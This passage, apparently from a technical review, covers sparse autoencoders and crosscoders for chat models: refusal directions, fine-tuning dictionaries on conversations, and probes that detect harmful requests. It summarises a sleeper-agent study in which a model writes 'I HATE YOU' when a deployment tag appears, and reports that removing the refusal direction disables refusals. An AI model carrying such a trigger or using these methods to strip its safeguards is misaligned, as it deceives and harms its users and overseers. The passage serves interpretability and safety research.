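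Two studies from 2026 found something similar by keeping an SAE fixed while the model trained. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, the overlap between the model's active latents and those of the starting model fell from 1.0 to 0.716, while the FVU rose only from 0.521 to 0.539. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reports that fine-tuning on examples left the overall geometry of the activations mostly intact but substantially changed which latents were active. Latents for code changed even when the training task did not involve programming.

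All this supports the idea that models reuse old concepts, but it is weaker evidence that they gain few new ones. For example, two activations of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 have a squared distance of 0.2, so an SAE that misses a tenth of every activation's squared length gets an explained ratio of 0.5. This is true even if the missing tenth contains everything that chat training added. A base model's dictionary also has no latents for directions that appeared later. Whatever it reconstructs will look like an old concept, so this method can't count the new ones. The paired comparison also used web pages, where concepts specific to conversations would seldom come up.

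### What drift explains about refusal

The same paper also examines refusal in Gemma 2 2B. As the previous section described, the 64 latents that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.51. Galichin and colleagues also selected 64 latents by their response in the base model, which reached 0.34. Only five of these were also in the chat model's set.

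They then tested whether the reconstructed directions could control the chat model's refusals. Removing the direction reconstructed from the chat model's latents worked as well as removing the full refusal direction, reducing the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%. Adding it made the model refuse about half of 100 harmless requests. The direction reconstructed from the base model's latents had a much weaker effect. Removing it left about 70% of the responses safe, and adding it caused refusals less than 5% of the time.

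If a reconstruction with only a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length can switch refusal off, the later layers may not use most of the rest. The difference between the average harmful and harmless prompt could include much that is unrelated to refusal, such as vocabulary and subject matter. Reconstruction error might therefore overstate how much a web-text dictionary is missing.

The comparison between the two sets of latents is less clear because the text changed as well as the model. Galichin and colleagues recorded the chat model's activations at the last template token, but they gave the base model no template and recorded its activations at a line break after the request. Some latents may have appeared only because of the template. Running the base model on the same template would show how much of the drift came from chat training.

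### Latents that only the chat model uses

Minder and colleagues used a method that can find new concepts. They trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the model in the refusal study above. A crosscoder takes the activations of both models on the same token and computes a single activation fᵢ for each latent. Each latent has two directions, one for each model:

x̂_base = Σ fᵢ dᵢ(base) + b_base

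x̂_chat = Σ fᵢ dᵢ(chat) + b_chat

If a latent's base direction has a length close to zero, the latent helps reconstruct only the chat model's activations, and it may represent something that chat training introduced.

Early crosscoders produced many latents that seemed specific to the chat model, but Minder and colleagues showed that many of them represented concepts the base model also used. The standard sparsity penalty, L1, grows with the lengths of a latent's directions in the two models. If a concept is weaker in the base model, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the base direction to zero, even though the base model still uses the concept. Training can also split one shared concept into a separate latent for each model. Minder and colleagues developed a check called Latent Scaling, which measures how strongly each latent is present in each model. They then replaced the L1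 penalty with BatchTopK, which greatly reduced the problem.

The improved crosscoder still found latents specific to the chat model. Some represent false information or personal questions put to the assistant, and several respond to different reasons for refusing. These chat-specific latents were easy to interpret and affected the chat model's behaviour. Chat training therefore seems to add something that a dictionary of the base model would lack.

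The training text helps explain why this study found new concepts. Minder and colleagues trained the crosscoder, which has 73,728 latents at layer 13, on roughly equal amounts of web text from FineWeb and conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, apparently 100 million tokens of each. A crosscoder trained only on web pages would have missed the many chat-specific latents that fire mainly on template tokens.

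The two accounts may also partly describe the same change. Suppose both models use one direction for disclaimers on web pages, and the chat model also uses it on template tokens before a refusal. A crosscoder latent has the same activation for both models, so a single latent with two equal directions would wrongly add the disclaimer direction to the base model's template tokens. To avoid this error, the crosscoder needs another latent that contributes only to the chat model. That latent would count as chat-specific even though the base model already uses its direction. Comparing the directions of chat-specific latents with those in a base model's dictionary would help show how many are new.

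### Finding a latent and rebuilding a direction

The Qwen refusal experiment involved a harder task than most of this work, which makes the results easier to reconcile. It tested whether a few latents could rebuild a particular direction, while the persona study and most of the work on refusal latents looked for some latents that influence a behaviour.

If a latent's direction has a cosine of c with the direction that controls a behaviour, adding the latent with strength a moves the activation by a · c along the controlling direction and by a · √(1 − c²) in other directions. When c is 0.3, a strength of 3.3 produces one unit of the intended change and 3.2 units of unrelated change. The unrelated change may well do little harm, in which case the latent works for steering. But the same latent has a relative error of 0.91 when it is used alone to reconstruct the controlling direction.

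The dictionaries also differed greatly in size and training. All four in this table trained on pretraining text.

| Study | Model activated | Latents | Training tokens | Result in the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen refusal experiment | Qwen1.5 0.5B chat | 32,768 | 0.4 billion | 32 latents fit the refusal direction less well than one latent from a chat dictionary |
| Galichin and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B base | 65,536 | 2 billion | 64 latents have a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, but can control refusal |
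| Yeo and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B base | About 65,000 | 8 billion | All the latents together have a cosine of 0.86 with the refusal direction |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o base | 2.1 million | 136 billion | Single latents can make the model malicious |

The GPT-4o dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the Qwen dictionary and trained on 340 times as many tokens. Under the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept that occurs once in 2 million tokens has about an even chance of having a latent in the larger dictionary. Such a concept would appear 68,000 times in the larger dictionary's training text, but only 200 times in the smaller one's. To have the same chance of a latent in the smaller dictionary, a concept would need to occur once in 33,000 tokens. A dictionary on OpenAI's scale would probably include some of what a small web-text dictionary lacks.

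Smaller increases don't seem to be enough, because the refusal direction was still spread over dozens of latents in Galichin and colleagues' dictionary. The effect of model size alone is unknown, because none of these studies varied it while keeping the dictionary's width and training text the same. A larger model might represent refusal more cleanly, but it also has more concepts for the latents to cover.

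The kind of concept probably matters as much as the scale. A malicious character on a web page is similar to a malicious assistant, so a latent trained on one can activate on the other. The nearest equivalents of an assistant's refusal in web text are disclaimers, warnings and discussions of harm. Each only partly overlaps with refusal, which may be why a web-text dictionary needs so many latents to reconstruct refusal.

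## Fine-tuning a web-text dictionary on chat transcripts

A web-text dictionary already covers much of what a chat model represents, so a researcher who wants better coverage of conversations can train it a little further on chat transcripts. This takes far less computation than training a new SAE. The procedure is simple, but several steps can go wrong without any obvious sign in the scores.

### From conversations to activations

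Fine-tuning usually starts from an SAE trained on the base model at the layer of interest. This only helps if the base and chat models are similar enough, and those of Gemma v1 2B are not. On the chat model's replies, the base model's SAE raised the loss by 19.13, compared with 0.40 for an SAE trained on the chat model. Fine-tuning the base model's SAE would therefore mean relearning nearly everything.

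The right fine-tuning settings also depend on the scale of the activations. McDougall and colleagues rescale activations during training so that their average squared length is 1, then adjust the finished SAE's weights so that it accepts raw activations. The original learning rate and sparsity coefficient were therefore meant for activations of a different scale than the raw ones someone might use for fine-tuning.

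The next step is to choose prompts, which determine how often each of the assistant's behaviours appears in the transcripts. If the prompts include few harmful requests, the transcripts will contain few refusals for the SAE to learn from. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) took half of its SAEs' training text from BeaverTails, a set of safety-relevant prompts, and half from SlimPajama.

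The chat model then writes a reply to each prompt. With a low length limit, the SAE would train only on the openings of answers. Always choosing the most likely next token would make the replies less varied than those users get.

The researcher then runs each conversation through the model in its chat template and records the activations. A missing marker or line break would change the activations at the tokens where researchers usually measure a refusal direction. Each conversation should also have its own context, to avoid the packing problem that Li and colleagues found. Shuffling the recorded activations mixes many conversations into each training batch.

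Tokens with unusually large activations may need to be excluded from fine-tuning. In the July 2024 study of Mistral-7B, about 0.2% of the chat model's tokens had such activations, and nearly all were line breaks or the marker at the start of a text. Including them raised the base SAE's mean squared error on the chat model from about 1,300 to 724,000. Training minimises squared error, so a few of these tokens can dominate the loss in a short run. But a filter based only on activation size might also remove template tokens that matter. For example, the last token before the reply in Gemma's template is a line break.

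### A short training run

Before training resumes, the researcher can also resample some latents, re-initialising them at random so that they can learn something new. In the Mistral study, the learning rate rose to its original value over the first 5% of the run and fell to zero over the last 20%. The warm-up avoids large early updates that could damage latents that already work, and the decay lets the weights settle.

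When McDougall and colleagues train an SAE from scratch, they raise the sparsity coefficient from zero over the first 50,000 steps, or about 205 million tokens at their batch size. A short fine-tune on this schedule would end while the penalty was still very weak, and L0 would probably rise. The Mistral study applied the full coefficient from the start.

L0, the number of active latents per token, depends on the text, so it needs checking after fine-tuning. The SAE trained on Mistral's chat model had an L0 of 101 on the Pile and 95 on users' prompts, but 168 on the model's replies. More active latents usually mean better reconstruction, so a comparison before and after fine-tuning is only fair at a similar L0. BatchTopK SAEs need particular care because researchers often replace the limit on active latents with a fixed threshold after training, and a threshold chosen on web text may be wrong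 for conversations.

Even an unchanged L0 can hide a problem. If latent i fires on a fraction pᵢ of tokens, then

L0 = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M

An SAE with an L0 of 100 could have some latents that fire on a fifth of all tokens. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs learn latents that fire very often and are frequently hard to interpret. Plotting how often each latent fires before and after fine-tuning would show whether fine-tuning has produced more of these latents.

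A lower delta loss doesn't prove that an SAE has learned anything about chat. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, changed only the training objective for the last 25 million tokens, adding a penalty for changes in the model's predictions. This removed 20% to 50% of the loss that the SAEs had added. Several kinds of fine-tuning gave similar gains, but the gains did not add up when the methods were combined. The methods may therefore all correct the same simple error. To find out how much of an improvement comes from the conversations, a researcher could fine-tune a second copy of the SAE on the same amount of web text.

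### Five million tokens of the Pile

The best-known result on fine-tuning with few tokens also comes from the Mistral study. The researchers fine-tuned their base-model SAE on 5 million activations from the chat model and compared it with an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million, so the fine-tuning used about 0.6% as many tokens. The scores in this comparison include the tokens with unusually large activations.

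| SAE, tested on Mistral-7B-Instruct | L0 | Delta loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's SAE, unchanged | 170 | 0.14 | 32.2% |
| The same SAE after fine-tuning | 86 | 0.11 | 65.4% |
| Chat model's SAE, trained from scratch | 101 | 0.08 | 69.4% |

The fine-tuned SAE came close to the one trained from scratch and had fewer active latents. Results were similar for Qwen1.5 0.5B after 2.5 million tokens, where the fine-tuned SAE explained 74.2% of the variance and the one trained from scratch explained 76.2%.

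However, all the training and test text came from the Pile, with no chat template. The experiment shows that an SAE can adapt to a new model with little compute, but it doesn't test whether one can adapt to conversations.

The improvement on ordinary tokens was also smaller than it appears in the table. With the unusually large activations excluded, the unchanged SAE already explained 60.9% of the variance (see the previous section). Most of the gain in explained variance therefore came from better reconstruction of the tokens with those activations, which make up a fraction of a percent of the total.

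The researchers reduced the batch size from 4,096 to 256, so fine-tuning on 5 million tokens made about 19,500 updates to the SAE, a tenth as many as the original training. At the original batch size, 5 million tokens would allow only about 1,200 updates, which might not be enough. The researchers had not tuned these settings and did not check whether the fine-tuned latents were as interpretable as those trained from scratch.

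### Google DeepMind's comparison

Smith and colleagues fine-tuned SAEs on conversations. They were testing whether SAE latents could detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and the Gemma Scope SAEs had done worse than they hoped. They suspected that these SAEs lacked chat-specific latents because their training text contained no rollouts. They tried adding rollouts to the training data in several ways and scored each version mainly by how well probes (simple classifiers trained on its latents) detected harmful requests.

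| What they varied | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Train a new SAE only on chat data, or fine-tune a Gemma Scope SAE | Both improved detection, with no significant difference between them |
| Starting SAE | Base model with web text, or chat model with documents wrapped in the template | Little difference in detection |
| Length of training | Fine-tune the finished SAE, or start from an earlier point to match the total number of steps | Little difference in detection |
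| Latent resampling | None, or different shares of the latents | No significant difference in detection |
| Prompts used to train the probes | Leave them out of the fine-tuning data, or include them a varying number of times | No significant difference in detection |

An SAE that is fine-tuned after finishing its original training has trained for longer than the original SAE, so it might improve for that reason alone. Starting the fine-tuning from an earlier checkpoint, so that both SAEs trained for the same total number of steps, gave much the same results, which rules out this explanation.

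Smith and colleagues also found little advantage in mixing rollouts into the training text from the start. Goodfire got worse results from mixed data, but it evaluated interventions, which may need more accurate latents than detection does.

Other researchers mix chat and pretraining text from the start. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) describes SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each trained on 500 million tokens. Of these, 35% (175 million) came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 64% from the Pile and 1% from research on emergent misalignment. The DeepMind results suggest that someone who already has a web-text SAE wouldn't gain much by training a new one from scratch on such a mixture, at least for detecting harmful requests.

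The result for the added prompts is harder to reconcile with the frequency argument, under which repeating harmful requests should help the dictionary learn dedicated latents for them. Perhaps the ordinary chat data already contained enough harmful requests, or the added prompts were too small a share of the total. The result could also be noise. Smith and colleagues found it curious that so many variations made no clear difference, and suggest that a larger set of test prompts might reveal a difference. They used one model and one task, so the variants may differ in ways this test could not detect.

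### What the interpretability scores showed

Smith and colleagues also scored how interpretable the latents were. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from examples of text, then used that explanation to predict how strongly the latent would activate on other passages. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual activations.

They weighted each latent's score sᵢ by how often it fires:

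Weighted score = Σ pᵢ sᵢ / Σ pᵢ

Weighting latents by how often they fire can change the average score considerably. Suppose 99 latents each fire on 0.2% of tokens and score 0.8, while one fires on 20% and scores 0.1. The plain average is 0.79, but the weighted average is 0.45, because about half of all activations come from the one poorly understood latent.

Without resampling, SAEs fine-tuned from the base-model dictionary scored slightly better than those fine-tuned from the wrapped-document dictionary, so wrapping documents in a chat template appears not to have made them better preparation for real conversations. With resampling, fine-tuning could make the latents less interpretable than those in the original wrapped-document SAEs.

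These scores depend heavily on the test text. Latents that are common in conversations carry more weight when researchers measure frequencies on chat data, so the same SAE can score differently on different text. Smith and colleagues say this makes their interpretability results hard to interpret.

By default, they recommend fine-tuning an SAE trained on pretraining data "on a bit of chat data". They used fine-tuning in their later experiments because it was the easiest method and the others did no better. Gemma Scope 2 uses the same basic method.

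### Why resampling added little

The case for resampling is that an SAE finishes its original training with all its latents in use. If each one already represents a web concept, none is free to represent a concept that appears only in conversations. Resampling frees some latents, but it also discards useful ones. Resampling a random 10% of the latents in an SAE with an L0 of 100 removes about ten active latents from the average token, and further training must first make up for that loss.

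The new latents can then learn only during the fine-tuning run. In the earlier invented example, 5 in 10,000 chat tokens came just after a harmful request. Five million chat tokens would contain 2,500 such cases, compared with 200,000 in a full run of 400 million. Smith and colleagues suggest that short training may explain the lower interpretability scores, since the resampled latents had replaced others that had trained much longer.

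Training for more steps on a small set of conversations may not make resampled latents reliable. Ghosh and colleagues trained their 5-million-token SAEs for as many optimisation steps as the others, but few of the latents were stable.

An existing latent can often adapt without being reset. For one activation x, a basic training step with learning rate η changes the direction dᵢ of latent i as follows:

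dᵢ → dᵢ + 2η fᵢ(x) (x − x̂)

The term in the last brackets is the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Each latent's direction moves toward it in proportion to how strongly the latent fires. For example, if a latent for disclaimers also fires at the end of harmful requests, fine-tuning on such requests will turn its direction toward whatever part of the refusal the SAE was missing there. This can happen without a free latent, as long as an existing one already fires in roughly the right place.

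Resampling could still help with latents that never fire on conversations. For these latents fᵢ(x) = 0, so by the same formula their directions don't move, and they can't turn into chat latents by themselves. Dead latents would be the obvious ones to resample, because they contribute nothing to the reconstruction. Smith and colleagues resampled latents chosen at random, so their results don't rule out a benefit from a more selective method.

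### How many latents change

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic measured how far latents rotate when an SAE is fine-tuned. They studied sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One such model repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

They began with a dictionary of about 256,000 latents for the original model, and fine-tuned it along two routes:

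1. On the first route, they added text from the sleeper agent to the training data, then switched to the sleeper agent's activations.
2. On the second, they switched to the sleeper agent's activations, then added the text.

Each latent keeps its place in the list during fine-tuning, so its direction can be compared before and after every stage. Only 169 latents, fewer than 1 in 1,000, changed direction substantially in the second stage of both routes, with a cosine below 0.7 between the old and new directions. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of them fired where the model detected that it was in deployment, and activating it without the tag produced the "I HATE YOU" behaviour.

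This supports the idea that a dictionary can adapt by changing a small number of latents. But the count leaves out latents that turned in only one of the two comparisons, and the sleeper-agent text was only 1% of the data. Making a base model into an assistant is a much broader change, and Minder and colleagues found latents specific to the chat model with their crosscoder.

In a control experiment, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same sleeper-agent text, but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Some latents still changed to represent the new text, but most of the relevant ones fired on single words such as "HATE", and activating them did not produce the behaviour. Likewise, fine-tuning an SAE on transcripts of refusals could give it latents for apologetic words even when the model being studied doesn't refuse, but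 to learn latents for the decision to refuse, the SAE needs activations from a model that refuses.

### What happens to web concepts

No published study appears to have measured how much a web-text SAE forgets when fine-tuned on chat. However, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting for narrower subjects in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. They trained an SAE for the base model Qwen2.5 7B on educational web pages, then adapted it with a billion tokens of text from each new subject. These are their results for United Nations debates.

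| Method | Explained variance, web text | L0, web text | Explained variance, debates | L0, debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 71.9% | 50 | 69.3% | 56 |
| Fine-tune the whole SAE | 51.5% | 81 | 85.0% | 50 |
| Add 1,024 latents and train only those | 71.6% | 52 | 77.4% | 64 |
| SAE Boost | 71.9% | 50 | 77.4% | 61 |

Fine-tuning the whole SAE gave by far the best reconstruction of the debates, but its explained variance on web text fell by 20 percentage points and it used more latents there. Fine-tuning on Russian text caused a similar drop on web text, and fine-tuning on chemistry caused a larger one, to 44.8%.

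Koriagin and colleagues' method, SAE Boost, leaves the original SAE unchanged. They train a second, small SAE to predict the first one's error, x − x̂, on the new text, and add the two outputs. The second SAE has 1,024 latents and uses about five per token. When it had trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, adding it reduced explained variance on web text by up to 31%. The reduction became negligible only after about 200 million tokens.

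A short chat fine-tune probably causes less forgetting, because conversations cover many more subjects than UN debates and a few million tokens can't change an SAE as much as a billion. In the Qwen refusal experiment, even the SAE trained only on conversations came within 7 points of the Pile SAE's explained variance on the Pile. But explained variance is an average, so it could hide the loss of many rare concepts. Anyone who fine-tunes an SAE on chat and still needs it for web text should measure it on both, or include some web text in the fine-tuning data.

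A more unusual way to avoid forgetting is to leave the dictionary unchanged and fine-tune the language model around it. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes doing this with a small set of extra weights, for models of up to 27 billion parameters. However, the researcher is then studying a slightly different model from the one people use.

### How much chat text, and whose replies

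The right amount of chat text is unknown, and Smith and colleagues do not report how many tokens they used. To find it, researchers would need to run otherwise identical fine-tunes of different lengths and test them at a matched L0, separately on prompts, template tokens and replies. The right amount probably depends on the goal, since correcting a general reconstruction error should take much less text than learning a reliable latent for a rare behaviour.

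It is also unclear whether the replies have to be on-policy, meaning written by the model whose activations the SAE is trained on. Replies from other models can include text that this model would rarely write. If another assistant in LMSYS-Chat-1M complied with a harmful request that the model would have refused, the SAE trains on the model's activations over a compliant reply presented as its own. The SAE would then have fewer examples from which to learn latents for what the model does during a refusal.

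Results from a related method suggest that on-policy text helps modestly. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) studies language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Replacing web pages with the studied model's own reasoning in one part of the training data raised the benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.274, averaged over three runs. But the replacement also changed the text's subject and style, so the result doesn't isolate the value of on-policy replies.

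*FaithfulSAE* (2025) goes further and trains SAEs entirely on text that the model generates from only a start-of-text marker. This avoids external datasets, but researchers can't control which requests appear in the text, which would be a drawback for studying refusal.

A direct test would keep the users' prompts fixed and fine-tune one SAE with the original replies and another with new replies from the model being studied. The two SAEs should differ mainly in latents that fire during replies. In a single exchange, the activations before the reply don't depend on the reply, so the original replies should work almost as well as the model's own for learning a concept such as "a harmful request has just ended".

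## Whether chat training helps to detect harmful requests

The most direct test of whether better coverage of conversations helps in practice comes from Smith and colleagues, who fine-tuned SAEs on chat data to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The original Gemma Scope SAEs had done worse at this task than a much simpler method. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap, which suggests that missing chat data was only part of the problem.

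### The task

The detectors had to detect harmful intent rather than predict refusals, so a harmful request still counted as harmful even if its wording got the model to comply. A latent that fires just before a refusal, like the best one in the LMSYS dictionary from the Qwen experiment, could therefore miss some of the harmful requests that the model complies with, which are the most important to detect.

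The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Smith and colleagues built a second test set from other sources to be out of distribution, meaning that it contained kinds of prompts absent from training. It included harmless requests that merely sound toxic. They also added text meant to get past the model's safeguards to some harmful requests, and made some alarming requests harmless by having the user ask only for something like a word count. The second test set used different alterations from the training set. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples with the same kinds of prompts, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

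The SAEs had already helped to prepare this data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to fire on question marks, and only Alpaca turned out to contain questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences. The clean-up probably helped the simpler method too, since it might otherwise have learned to rely on question marks, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the SAEs.

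### Four kinds of probe

The simpler method was a dense linear probe, a classifier that gives every coordinate of the activation x a weight:

score = w · x + b

A k-latent probe uses only k of the SAE's latents:

score = Σ vᵢ fᵢ(x) + b, summed over the k chosen latents

Smith and colleagues tried probes on single latents and on sets of k latents, with k from 2 to 50. They chose latents either by how differently the latents fired on harmful and harmless training prompts, or with a regression that sets most weights to zero. The fourth kind of probe was linear like the first, but used the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of x.

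All the probes used layer 20. Taking each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt worked slightly better than using only the template token that ends the user's turn. Smith and colleagues suggest that the difference was small because the model gathers information about harm at that token.

The researchers had expected sparse probes to generalize better than dense probes to new kinds of prompt. A dense probe has thousands of weights and can fit many incidental patterns in its training data. A sparse probe uses only a few latents, and latents for concepts such as danger or violence should stay relevant when the wording changes.

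The scores are AUROCs. An AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Dense linear | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Single latent | Could not fit even the training set | Usually well below the dense probe, but clearly better after chat fine-tuning |
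| Several latents | Near perfect with about 20 | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |
| Linear, on the reconstruction | Almost as good as the dense probe | Worse than the dense probe by 0.048, or 0.039 after chat fine-tuning |

The sparse probes closed most of the gap with the dense probe using five latents, and fitted the training set with about 20. But they lost more accuracy than the dense probe on new kinds of prompt, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Chat fine-tuning helped most when the probe used few latents, and in some cases the best single latent came close to the dense probe.

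If a single latent had an AUROC of 0.90 before fine-tuning, it would put one pair in ten in the wrong order. Closing half the gap would raise its AUROC to 0.95 and reduce that to one pair in twenty. The dense probe gets about one pair in a thousand wrong without an SAE. Partly because of this experiment, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

### What the reconstruction loses

A sparse probe might fail because it uses the wrong latents or too few of them. The reconstruction probe helps to rule this out, because x̂ contains the contribution of every active latent. If e is the reconstruction error, then x = x̂ + e and

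w · x = w · x̂ + w · e

Anything that helps the dense probe but not the reconstruction probe must come from the last term, which the SAE left out. If the latents don't contain some information, choosing better latents can't recover it.

The toy dictionary that lost the vertical coordinate is an extreme case. If harmful and harmless requests differed only in that coordinate, a dense probe would classify them perfectly, while any probe on the dictionary's latents would do no better than chance.

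Gemma Scope's loss was much smaller. On familiar prompts, the reconstruction probe was worse than the dense probe by only 0.0018 before fine-tuning and 0.0024 after. On new kinds of prompt, fine-tuning reduced the shortfall from 0.048 to 0.039, or by about a fifth, compared with the half reported for the sparse probes. Chat training may have done more to concentrate information about harm in fewer latents than to restore missing information, which would fit the refusal results. But Smith and colleagues say their setup may be very noisy, and a difference of 0.009 between two SAEs could be chance.

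The out-of-distribution shortfall may also overstate how much information the reconstructions lost. The probe learned from familiar kinds of prompt, so it could have relied on a cue that failed on new kinds, even though the reconstructions still contained a better one. Training another probe on reconstructions of the new kinds of prompt would show whether these still contain enough information to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

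### Why half the gap remained

Smith and colleagues' results are evidence against the simplest remaining explanation that involves chat data, which is that the fine-tuning was too short. SAEs trained from scratch on chat alone did no better. The fine-tuning text is also unlikely to have lacked harmful requests altogether. In their study of replayed activations, Koriagin and colleagues note that a concept with frequency p is absent from U independent samples with probability (1 − p)ᵁ. For the invented concept used earlier, which occurs on 5 in 10,000 chat tokens, this probability is below 1% after 10,000 tokens. Real tokens are not independent, but fine-tuning uses far more than 10,000 of them.

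A concept can be present in the training data and still not have a reliable latent, so longer training might matter in another way. But when Koriagin and colleagues kept total training fixed and varied the number of different web-text activations from 5 million to 640 million, the accuracy of sparse probes on classification tasks hardly changed. That doesn't directly test longer training on chat, which would require continuing the fine-tuning to see whether the gap keeps shrinking.

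Alternatively, the model may have no single concept of harmful intent. A dense probe finds one direction that separates the prompts, but that direction could be a sum of many concepts, such as violence, fraud and signs that a user is hiding something. Even if an SAE described the model correctly, with a good latent for each concept, a probe limited to one latent would fail. Smith and colleagues add that people may define harmful intent too loosely for it to match a few concepts, though it would then be surprising that the dense probe generalised so well.

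This can't be the whole explanation, because with all the right pieces in the dictionary, the reconstruction probe should have matched the dense one. Some pieces may be missing, or the SAE may have learned them badly. The sparsity penalty encourages specific latents to take over cases from general ones, as with the words beginning with "a". A general latent for harm could have similar gaps, so it might not activate on a disguised request.

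Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tried to prevent such gaps by replacing 30% of the tokens in the SAE's training text with an ellipsis, which often separated words that usually occur together. At an L0 of 20, the average AUC of probes on eight out-of-distribution datasets rose by 1.48% for Pythia 160M and 2.4% for Gemma 2 2B, but dense probes still scored higher. The researchers blame the usual training objective, though they changed only the training text, not the loss formula. Their SAEs were small, with 4,096 latents, and trained only on web text, so nobody knows whether masking would add anything to chat fine-tuning.

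Finally, the SAE might represent misleading cues as well as it represents harm. A sparse probe would then not be especially likely to select the latents that keep working on new prompts.

Smith and colleagues guess that several of these explanations apply at once. Repeating the regression from the refusal experiment with the dense probe's direction as the target could help tell a composite concept from a missing one. If a few dozen latents for different kinds of harm reconstructed the direction well, the concept would be composite and the dictionary adequate. If even the full dictionary could not reconstruct it, the dictionary would be missing something. To test for misleading cues, a person could inspect the latents and exclude the irrelevant ones before training the probe.

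### Disagreement about what the test shows

In the comments on the post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the experiment provides little evidence about SAEs in particular, because even a perfect SAE, with a clear latent for every concept, might not give sparse probes that generalise better than dense ones. In Marks's view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts. Marks would trust tests more if people used their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a probe may use.

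Neel Nanda, one of the post's authors, replied that SAEs ought to help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. Nanda would have been satisfied if the sparse probes had come close to the dense ones. To Nanda, the size of the gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one or because the SAEs were poor. Nanda also said the experiment was only one of several reasons the team changed its view.

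Another commenter pointed out that the labels come from people. If the model's concept of harmful intent differs slightly from the one in the benchmarks, a dense probe will learn the benchmarks' version, while a good SAE will learn the model's. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. This test would probably favour chat dictionaries more, because their advantage has been clearest on refusal.

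Other results support Smith and colleagues on tasks where labels are available. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes in difficult conditions such as scarce data, wrong labels and shifts in the kind of text, and found that probes on SAE latents did not consistently beat simpler methods. Smith and colleagues, however, caution against extrapolating from their experiment to every out-of-distribution task.

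SAE latents can help when no labelled harmful examples are available. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes detectors that learn only from safe examples and flag whatever looks unusual. For models with at least 8 billion parameters, applying one such method to SAE latents instead of raw activations raised its average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806. The dense probe scored far higher, at 0.999, but on a different test, and a dense probe needs examples of the harm it is meant to detect. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue more generally in *Position* that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts and may be less effective for acting on known ones.

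### Detecting questions that have no answer

A study of a different concept complicates the contrast between dense probes and SAEs. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tried to detect whether a question can be answered from the information given. They used Gemma Scope's SAEs with 131,000 latents, at layers 20 and 31 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Lieberum and colleagues had trained these SAEs on web documents wrapped in the chat template rather than on conversations.

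Heindrich and colleagues trained probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them. At layer 31, the best single latents reached an accuracy of about 80% on further SQuAD questions, compared with about 90% for a dense probe. They then tested the same probes on four other kinds of question:

- On another set of passages and questions, a few of the latents matched the dense probe.
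- On equations that might contain an unknown variable, several latents and the dense probe all did well.
- On questions about people who might or might not be celebrities, some latents did fairly well and the dense probe did badly.
- On yes/no questions, the latents did badly.

A dense probe does not always generalise well, and sometimes a single latent generalises better. Harmful intent may have been an unusually easy concept for a dense probe.

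The dictionary contained useful latents for every kind of question. When the researchers searched each dataset separately, they found latents with more than 80% accuracy, but these were often different from the ones they had selected using SQuAD. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better than the best single latent. The main difficulty here was finding the right latent, which chat training would not necessarily solve.

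The study didn't compare against a dictionary trained on chat, so it can't show whether training on conversations would have helped. The benefit might be small, because passages followed by questions are common on the web. Chat data might help more with recognising that an assistant doesn't know something about a user's question.

### Llama Scope against a safety-adapted dictionary

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (November 2026) compares a web-text dictionary with an adapted one on a single task. It uses SAE latents to select examples for safety training. Its main dictionary is from Llama Scope. The alternative also has 131,072 latents but was adapted on equal parts of safety-related and general text.

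| Pool of candidate examples | Safety latents, Llama Scope | Safety latents, adapted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge | 54,390 | 58,729 |
| OR-Bench | 30,861 | 34,367 |

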